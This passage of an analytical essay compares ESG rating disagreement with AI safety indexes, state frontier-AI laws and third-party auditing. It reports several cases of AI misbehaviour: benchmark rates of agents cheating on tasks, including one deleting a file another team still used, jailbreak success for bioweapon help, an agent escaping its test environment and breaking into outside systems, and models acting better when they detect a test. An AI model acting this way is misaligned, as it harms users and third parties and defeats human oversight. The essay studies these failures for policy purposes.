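A safety gate also requires less agreement than a ranking does, because it only has to exclude the worst suppliers. The evidence is mixed on whether raters can identify them. *Aggregate Confusion* found that raters agreed more about the bottom of the list, where 23 companies were in every agency's lowest 20%, than about the top. Christensen and colleagues found the most disagreement about companies with the lowest average ratings, followed by those with the highest. The results may differ because *Aggregate Confusion* compared only companies that all six agencies covered, which tended to remove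 poor performers, and these may be harder to judge.

### Who pays the raters?

Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, whereas borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. Berg and colleagues therefore think ESG raters avoid ratings shopping, in which a company hires whichever agency will score it best.

If a buyer accepts a good score from any recognised agency, each supplier will send its best one. Suppose six agencies each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad supplier. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one will pass it. Real agencies share some mistakes, so the chance would be lower. A buyer could avoid most of this risk by naming one agency in advance.

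Takeovers have also given some ESG raters a financial interest in the companies they rate. In 2019 Moody's bought Vigeo Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM, and both new owners earn much of their money from companies that pay for credit ratings. Xuanbo Li, Yun Lou and Liandong Zhang found that after the takeovers, the ESG raters began to give higher scores to companies that were already paying the new owner.

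The European Union adopted a regulation on ESG raters in 2024 that applies from 2 July 2026. Raters that operate in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator. They must explain their methods and may not sell consulting, audits or credit ratings from the same legal entity. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must disclose the weight it gives each.

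These rules address conflicts of interest, though a corporate group can still own both a rating company and a consulting company. They will probably do less to reduce disagreement, because raters can still choose their own methods. Raters must now disclose their weights, but differences in weights cause only a small part of the disagreement. Buyers should find it easier to see why two raters disagree, but the rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect.

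### The case for letting raters disagree

People have different ideas of what makes a company responsible, so Berg and colleagues regard disagreement over scope as unavoidable and perhaps desirable. An investor who cares about the climate and one who cares about labour rights have good reason to use different ratings. Companies may also find it harder to game six formulas than one.

Raters can also agree and be wrong. The big credit rating agencies gave their top grade to many of the same mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. A buyer who took their agreement as a sign of accuracy would have lost a lot of money.

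But these arguments justify differences in scope much better than differences in measurement. If two raters both score a company's safety record, and one puts it near the top and the other near the bottom, at least one of them is misleading its customers. KLD's and Sustainalytics' scores for responsible marketing had a correlation of −0.5, so one agency often praised companies that the other criticised.

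Averaging several ratings helps if their errors are random. If six ratings correlate with one another at 0.54, their average would correlate at about 0.88 with the average of six similar ratings. Some errors already seem to cancel out within each agency's own scores, since the agencies agree more on overall environmental performance (0.53) than on water or energy. However, an average also mixes subjects the buyer cares about with others, so a buyer concerned about one subject would do better to ask for the figures on that subject.

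The disagreement also hurts suppliers. When raters look for different things, a company that wants to improve cannot tell which change its customers will reward.

### Do AI raters agree?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published grades for nine AI developers. Seven outside experts graded the companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, or a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

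*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how much developers disclose about their main models. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data or how well its safeguards work. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Shared definitions and a yes-or-no choice made agreement easier for them than for ESG analysts at rival agencies, who have neither.

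Eight companies appear in both indexes. The table gives each company's rank among the eight, and *d* is the difference between its two ranks:

| Company | Future of Life Institute score | Rank | Transparency score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
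| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

The transparency scores for Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and those for Meta and Mistral come from Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The other three scores come from an article on the news site Aigazine, *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. They are probably right, because with them the scores of all 13 companies average 40.69, the same mean that Wan and colleagues report.

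Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if they have opposite orders, is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

That looks much better than the 0.54 for ESG ratings, but it rests on only eight companies. Even if they were a random sample, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to above 0.95. Small changes to the data also shift the correlation a lot. DeepSeek is one point ahead of Meta on transparency, and if it had scored two points lower, the correlation would be 0.86. Leaving DeepSeek out raises it to 0.93.

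Both indexes put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five companies, and this accounts for most of their agreement. If each index had ordered the companies within those two groups at random, the expected correlation between their rankings would still be 0.71. Among the lower five alone, the actual correlation is 0.20. Buyers could use either index to tell the top three from the rest, but not to choose between lower-ranked companies such as Meta and DeepSeek.

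Even the agreement about the leaders does not independently confirm that they are safer, because both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish and give credit for some of the same things. These include revealing the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and having a whistleblower policy. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps its practices secret. A secretive developer will do badly on both indexes for the same reason that ESG raters agree about companies that do not disclose.

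SaferAI also ranked Anthropic's safety framework first and OpenAI's second, though it had helped to write one of the frameworks it ranked. The Future of Life Institute's experts graded the frameworks themselves, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

The indexes also have different aims. IBM scored 95 for transparency, the highest score in the index's three years, and the two runners-up, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. None of the three appears in the Future of Life Institute's index, which concentrates on developers of the most capable models. A company can earn transparency points by publishing bad test results, so a buyer should treat IBM's score as a sign that it can get information from the company, and should still check what that information shows.

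Companies' cooperation also affected the transparency scores. Each company could challenge its initial score, and scores rose by almost ten points on average during that stage. Only 30% of the companies that Wan and colleagues approached agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral.

Average transparency fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 items and left only nine unchanged, so the fall reflects both stricter questions and less disclosure. Meta, for example, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and its score dropped from 60 to 31. Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. They suspect that major companies want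 to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a very good one. If so, an index can push companies away from the bottom, which is roughly what a procurement gate tries to do.

### What an AI company's grade leaves out

The Future of Life Institute's grading criteria reflect its own views about AI. They include whether a company endorsed a call the institute organised in 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's survey. This year the institute added military use. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", a few months after the Pentagon blacklisted the company for limiting military use. A peace organisation and a defence ministry could agree on all the facts about a company's military work and still want to give it opposite grades.

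A company with a better overall grade can also do worse on what matters to a particular buyer. Meta finished well ahead of two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai, overall. But on current harms, which includes safety benchmark results and protection of users' privacy, Meta received a D− and the Chinese companies each received a C−. A city choosing an assistant for residents would probably care more about that grade than about the overall one.

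The institute assigned experts to the areas they knew best and had them grade companies side by side, which may limit the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much the seven experts disagreed. A panel that unanimously gave a company a C could produce the same average as one split between A and F.

A grade for a company can't replace a test of its product. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for individual models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using.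 Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Developer's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | C | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | C | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C+ | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | C | 18.6% |
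| Grok 4.7 | xAI | F | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | C | 62.8% |

Google has one safety framework and one grade, but it sells a model that cheats in one run out of twelve and another, Gemini 3.8 Flash, that cheats in almost two out of three. Flash did worse than the model from xAI, which failed the institute's assessment. Flash is Google's cheaper and faster line, so a buyer that chose Google for its grade and then picked a product on price could easily end up with it.

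Smaller differences in the table are less reliable because, with only 25 scenarios, the margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also cheated in 4.1% of runs, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance, but a buyer should not reject a model that cheated in 4% of runs in favour of one that cheated in 3%.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers and is working on new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also rates. For another evaluator, the non-profit Transluce, the *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from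 donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees, though it had never carried out a paid evaluation.

Gray Swan also tests for severe harm to outsiders, which few buyers ask about. Single attempts to trick a model into helping with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 15 times would have a 62% chance of succeeding at least once against Neon and a 36% chance against Astra.

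A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. Gray Swan measures how often agents follow instructions that attackers have hidden in the web pages or emails they read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, although several had cheated more often than their rivals from OpenAI. A company that wants an agent to sort incoming email might therefore choose a different model than a company that wants an agent to manage its files.

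## Would AI safety follow the path of environmental reporting?

AI safety is already on a different path from environmental reporting, because legal requirements came much sooner. Companies published environmental reports voluntarily for more than twenty years before the EU's first general reporting law took effect, and investors spent much of that time working out what to ask for. California began to require safety frameworks in January 2026, less than three years after Anthropic published the first one, and nobody has settled what a good framework contains.

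The new state laws also address different problems from most purchasing rules. They cover severe harm to third parties, which few buyers ask about, but not whether a product gives its buyer correct answers. Buyers may therefore end up enforcing reliability and leaving catastrophic risks to governments.

### Incidents, askers and sellers

AI's closest equivalent to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill happened in July 2026. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own and that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test.

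On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up pre-release testing of frontier models. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The break-in was probably not decisive, despite the timing, because Obernolte already had a draft in early June and the governor of Illinois had signed that state's law on 6 July. It also gave buyers little to act on, because the failure happened in OpenAI's own testing and not in anything they had bought. Large companies were slow to act after the oil spill too, and it took four years for the first Fortune 500 company to join CERES.

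Companies responded when many powerful investors asked them the same question at once. AI buyers are more scattered. The US government comes closest to matching CDP's 35 investors, but it has used its contracts mostly to ask about data, accuracy and neutrality. The GovAI Coalition has hundreds of members, but each decides alone whether to reject a vendor. Shareholders have less leverage over AI companies than they had over oil companies, because the founders of Meta and of Google's parent company hold most of the votes and can defeat any resolution.

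On the other hand, AI buyers have so few sellers to ask that a handful of large customers could question all of them in a week. CDP started with 500 companies, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs.

Although the small number of AI developers helps buyers who want answers, it weakens buyers who want concessions. Suppose a bank will use only a model whose developer allows outside testing, and each developer has a 30% chance of agreeing. With 50 developers, the bank would almost certainly find one that agrees. With five, there is a 17% chance that all of them refuse, and the bank must then drop its condition or go without a model. The real chance that all five refuse is probably higher, because developers watch one another and would tend to refuse together.

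A better reason for optimism, at least about reliability, is that unreliable AI can harm the buyers themselves. A car maker loses nothing when a supplier's paint shop pollutes a river, but a city whose AI assistant invents parking rules gets the complaints and perhaps the lawsuits. Buyers therefore have a stronger commercial motive to demand reliable products than they ever had to demand environmental reporting.

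Severe harm is more like carbon emissions, since most of the damage falls on other people. Environmental reporting spread anyway, partly because some investors own shares in every industry and would lose money wherever the damage fell. A pension fund that owns 0.1% of all listed companies would likewise lose $2 billion in an AI disaster that wiped $2 trillion off their value, so it has a much better financial reason than a city to ask developers about catastrophic risk.

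### No tonne of safety

Companies can add up their carbon dioxide emissions because a tonne from a boiler warms the planet as much as a tonne from a truck, and investors can compare the totals between competitors. AI failures have no common unit. An AI system fails when it invents a parking rule and when it gives useful advice on growing a pathogen, but nobody can say how many of the first failure equal one of the second, so buyers have to choose among separate tests.

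AI products also change faster than the emissions that environmental reports cover. A factory's annual emissions figure stays roughly right until the next one. Suppose a developer releases a new version of its model every eight weeks, and an auditor needs twelve weeks to examine one version and another four to publish. Two newer versions will be out when the report appears, and eight by the time the next annual report replaces it. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, concludes from this pace of change that detailed rules will not work. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

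But buyers can test AI systems themselves, whereas investors could never meter a steelworks' carbon emissions. A city, for example, can keep a set of questions about permits and parking hidden from the vendor and rerun it after an update. A few hundred questions would catch common errors but miss rare, dangerous ones. Measurability, like exposure to harm, therefore gives buyers a much better chance of securing reliable products than protection against severe risks.

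### Law before a standard

Environmental reporting took from 1989 to 2023 to converge on the first two standards from the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). American states didn't wait for a similar convergence in AI before making it compulsory to publish a safety framework, which the biggest AI developers already did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs that a consensus is forming around such frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

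However, regular reporting does not yet amount to a common standard. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that SB 53, the state's AI safety law, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. The EU's 2014 sustainability reporting law gave companies the same freedom, and the EU replaced it in 2022 after investors complained.

Illinois and New York have followed California in passing AI safety laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws share nearly identical definitions, and that OpenAI endorses them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois. The laws probably affect the other 60% too, since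 a developer would find it awkward to manage catastrophic risk differently in each state.

The main duties in all three states fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

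| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | What a buyer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; summarise risk assessments for each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | The framework and the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar, but with a more detailed framework, registration, and incident reports within 72 hours | The framework and the summaries |
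| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar to New York's, plus an independent audit every year | A redacted audit report |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Document the model; for the most capable models, assess and limit severe risks | Technical documentation, for companies that build on the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Whatever the evaluators publish |
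| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Federal approval before release | The approval, which every new model would need |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests, binding standards, liability to third parties | Assurance that a model met the government's standard |

### What buyers can learn from the state laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Buyers can now count on a summary of each large developer's risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a model. They won't see the incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A buyer will be able to learn, for example, that developers reported four serious incidents,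 but not whether its own supplier was involved.

The state might not have received a report of July's break-in. If nobody is killed or hurt, an incident usually counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue at length over whether an agent breaking out of a test environment meets that definition.

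New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires only a description. A new state office, funded by developers, will run the scheme and can write further regulations, so New York could later demand more specific evidence without passing another law. Large developers must register to offer a frontier model in the state, so registration will show buyers only that a vendor has obeyed the law.

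The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will produce the first document written by someone other than the developer. An auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days, the developer must publish the report and a summary, though it may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why.

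The auditor checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for biological risk each month and misses two months in a year, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and does so once. The auditor would have to report the first developer's lapse if it was material, but could give the second a clean report. Since most frameworks promise little, a company could pass its audit by keeping very modest promises. The audit would then close a policy–practice gap but not the means–ends gap.

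All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This may be the most useful provision for a buyer, because it discourages developers from making up the claims they publish. The penalties are modest, though. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York can charge $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as can Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest developer that the main duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York's law gives buyers no right to sue, so a city that relied on a false statement would need a remedy already written into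 its contract.

### Europe and Washington

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets AI Act duties that began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties was due to start a year later. Developers must give companies that build on their models documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. This would help the small firm that sells a parking-fines assistant, but the city would still have to get the information from the firm. Detailed reports on severe risks go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most.

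In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors could therefore be at work a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and buyers will gain little from it unless the auditors publish their findings.

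Each of the three proposals in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A federal licence like the one the MONITOR Act proposes would make a separate safety gate partly redundant. Every new model available to buyers would already be approved, so approval would not help them choose between models.

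The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which no purchasing rule can do. A developer would then have to count part of *pD*, the expected damage to outsiders, among its own costs, and would have a reason to reduce it even if no customer asked. The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would begin about a year after Illinois's audits.

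None of this is certain to last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June 2026 draft from Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Climate politics moved just as far in the other direction, with the SEC abandoning its climate rule within about a year of adopting it.

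The courts could narrow the AI laws too, by applying the Ninth Circuit's distinction between a company's own emissions figures and its judgements on a contested subject. A developer might argue that a test result is a fact, like an emissions figure, while an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion. If a court agreed, buyers might get test results without the developer's explanation of what they mean.

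### Can buyers do a regulator's work?

If the laws are weak or short-lived, more depends on the market. Tomei and colleagues argue that four kinds of private pressure can govern AI alongside regulation: insurance, auditing, procurement and the checks investors make before funding a company. All four would need standard disclosures so that people without AI expertise could compare companies. Tomei and colleagues also point out that uncertainty about AI already puts businesses off using it, so a vendor that can reduce that uncertainty has a selling point.

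They draw their examples from other industries. After critics found weaknesses in Zoom's encryption during the pandemic, the company hired outside security firms and strengthened the encryption. Owners of commercial buildings replaced their roofs when insurers raised premiums. BP lost $105 billion in market value after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and investors pressed it to disclose more about its risks.

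In all three examples, the people applying the pressure had their own money or data at stake. BP's investors lost money largely because the law made the company pay. It spent $65 billion on cleanup and claims, and without that liability much of the loss would have stayed with people along the Gulf coast. Tomei and colleagues also credit investors with pushing BP towards renewable energy, but BP sharply cut its planned spending in that area in February 2025.

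The mathematics in their paper shows another way for market pressure to fail. In their formula for risk-adjusted value, E(X) − λ·σ(X), they let the buyer's aversion to risk, λ, depend on how much less the buyer knows than the seller:

λ(*I*) = λ₀ · e^(*sI*)

*I* is the gap in knowledge, λ₀ is the buyer's aversion when there is no gap, and *s* is positive if ignorance makes the buyer more cautious and negative if it makes the buyer less so. Suppose an AI product has an expected return of $100,000 with a standard deviation of $60,000, and λ₀ is 1. A fully informed buyer would value it at $40,000. Now let *I* be 1:

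| How the buyer reacts to ignorance | λ | Value to the buyer | Effect of full disclosure on that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious (*s* = 0.5) | 1.65 | about $1,000 | Rises by $39,000 |
| Less cautious (*s* = −0.5) | 0.61 | about $64,000 | Falls by $24,000 |

Vendors have an incentive to disclose everything when buyers are cautious, but to keep quiet when buyers are overconfident. Tomei and colleagues themselves say that buyers underestimate risk during periods of hype. At those times, vendors may gain by withholding the information that Tomei and colleagues want disclosed, and someone outside the market would have to make disclosure compulsory.

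Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, objects to governing AI through public purchasing. In the Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity*, he compares AI to toys. A school that buys toys does not test the paint for poison, because laboratories and regulators have already done so. He thinks it is just as unreasonable to expect public buyers to act as small AI safety institutes. They lack the technical skill and the position of a regulator, and companies can easily step in with standards and self-assessments that suit themselves. He doesn't think private certification would solve the problem, because buyers who can't judge an AI system can't judge its auditor either.

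There is good evidence that public buyers lack the skill. *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* (Sanchez-Graells, 2025) cites a United Nations working group's finding that public buyers have little time or opportunity to question vendors' claims. Britain's National Audit Office found that the government has too few people with commercial skills in digital technology.

Public buyers can become more skilled, but their lack of independence is harder to fix. In a 2023 paper on "regulation by contract", Sanchez-Graells argues that a public buyer has to control its own use of AI as well as the supplier's product. If an agency has promised ministers that software for detecting benefit fraud will save money, it has a strong reason not to find fault with that software. He would prefer an independent authority to license public uses of AI, though he concedes there is no political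 will for one.

Emily Royall, who led San Antonio's evaluation of new technology for seven years, is more hopeful about buyers. Her account in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) partly answers Sanchez-Graells, though she does not address him directly. Her team ran nearly 30 pilots and found, for instance, that software trained on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on San Antonio's streets. A city can evidently learn to test products, but when the team wrote its requirements into larger purchases, it found that San Antonio alone had too little leverage.

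Royall proposes that many governments buy AI through one shared contract with common performance benchmarks, as they already do for office supplies and cloud services. A vendor that met the benchmarks could sell to all of them, which would also help small firms enter the market. Pooling would give the governments more leverage and let them share the cost of one skilled team of testers. It would do less to make the testing independent, because every member would still be a customer that wanted the product. Royall also agrees with Sanchez-Graells that AI lacks the independent laboratories that buyers of other risky goods rely on.

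He argues that a laboratory can test paint without knowing which toy it will go on, whereas the risks of AI depend on how people use it. That is convincing for accuracy and fairness, which a city has to check against its own residents' questions, but less so for severe risk. Whether a model can give expert help with a pathogen depends mainly on the model and its safeguards, whoever the customer is. A central laboratory could test for that once on behalf of all buyers, who are badly placed to do it themselves.

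### Where this could lead

AI safety would become a real minimum if buyers set thresholds, tested against them and turned away vendors that failed, much as Energy Star now withdraws its label from products that fail a retest. The sign of this would be a large developer losing contracts it would otherwise have won, with a failed safety test given as the reason in award notices or in losing bidders' legal challenges. The best-documented case so far of an AI developer losing government business over safety is the opposite, because the Pentagon rejected Anthropic for keeping safety limits.

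A minimum that vendors could meet with paperwork alone would look successful because almost all of them would pass, while results from independent tests of their products would vary as widely as before. Suppose that in 2028 about 98% of vendors satisfy a standard safety questionnaire, but the models they sell still cheat in anywhere from 1% to 60% of test runs. The questionnaire would exclude very few vendors, and buyers would learn almost nothing from it. This could easily happen if buyers ask large developers only whether they have a safety framework, because SB 53 already requires them to publish one.

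At present, the most likely course is that buyers and insurers will deal with product reliability and governments will deal with severe risk. Buyers have the motive and the means to check whether an assistant gives correct answers, and the new laws concern harms that buyers rarely ask about. More contracts would provide a refund if the product missed an accuracy threshold, but on severe risk they would require only that the supplier obey the law. Protection against severe risk would then depend entirely on laws with small fines and an uncertain future. If a court or a new Congress weakened those laws, buyers would have to start asking about severe risk again after years of leaving it to governments.

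## Who should check AI safety claims, and who should pay them?

Someone other than the seller should choose the checker and set the fee. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories picked and paid their own pollution auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as legal. When researchers chose and paid the auditors instead, and also checked their work, false reports fell by 80%.

Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside their offices, sometimes without paying them a fee. But the developers still decide who comes in, how much they see and which evidence they may publish. A buyer therefore gets a more trustworthy conclusion than the vendor's own, but has little chance to examine the evidence behind it.

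### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hired an auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that the system looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new licence every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to do audits. But the regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

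Auditors also charged suspiciously little. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories paid 24,000 on average. People in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A reputation for leniency also brought auditors business, because factories could hire whoever promised a clean report.

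The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
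- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a 20% back-check rate makes it risky for an auditor to invent readings repeatedly. If an auditor invented readings at ten factories, and each had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the engineers would have an 89% chance of visiting at least one.

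Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked factories under the old system without warning their auditors, and found that 29% of the audit reports were false. Many of the false reports put pollution just below the legal limit, where it would attract little attention. Under the new system, about 6% were false. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors.

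Pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could offset a higher fee with a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win the next job. They also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

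### What a lenient checker does to a certificate

Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of a pass to a buyer:

P(safe | pass) = P(safe) × P(pass | safe) / [P(safe) × P(pass | safe) + P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60% of the AI products on a market are safe and that 95% of the safe ones pass. Out of 1,000 products, 600 are safe and 570 of those get a certificate. Everything then depends on what happens to the 400 unsafe ones:

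| Share of unsafe products that pass | Unsafe products with a certificate | All products with a certificate | Chance that a certified product is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 380 | 950 | 60% |
| 70% | 280 | 850 | 67% |
| 20% | 80 | 650 | 88% |

A buyer who picked a product at random would have a 60% chance of getting a safe one. Choosing only products certified by the checker who passes 70% of unsafe products would raise that chance to just 67%, and relying on the checker who passes 95% of them would leave it at 60%. But lenient checkers certify more products, so a government that judged its scheme by the number of certified products would prefer them.

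These leniency rates are plausible. If we assume that half of the readings in Gujarat actually broke the limit, auditors on the old terms passed 58% of the illegal readings, and auditors on the new terms passed about 12%.

### Where AI differs from a smokestack

Factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. The regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. But an AI vendor with a bad audit may face no penalty unless buyers refuse to buy from it.

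Random assignment also needs enough auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and those few often work with several developers.

Back-checks could be easier for AI models than for factories, because a second tester can rerun the same questions on the same version of a model without a site visit. But rerunning a test can't show whether a company's safeguards would stop an attack that nobody has tried. An AI model may also behave better if it recognises a test, just as Gujarat's factories could run more cleanly on the day they knew the auditor was coming.

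Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught July's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concludes that evaluators need to work inside the developer.

### METR inside Anthropic

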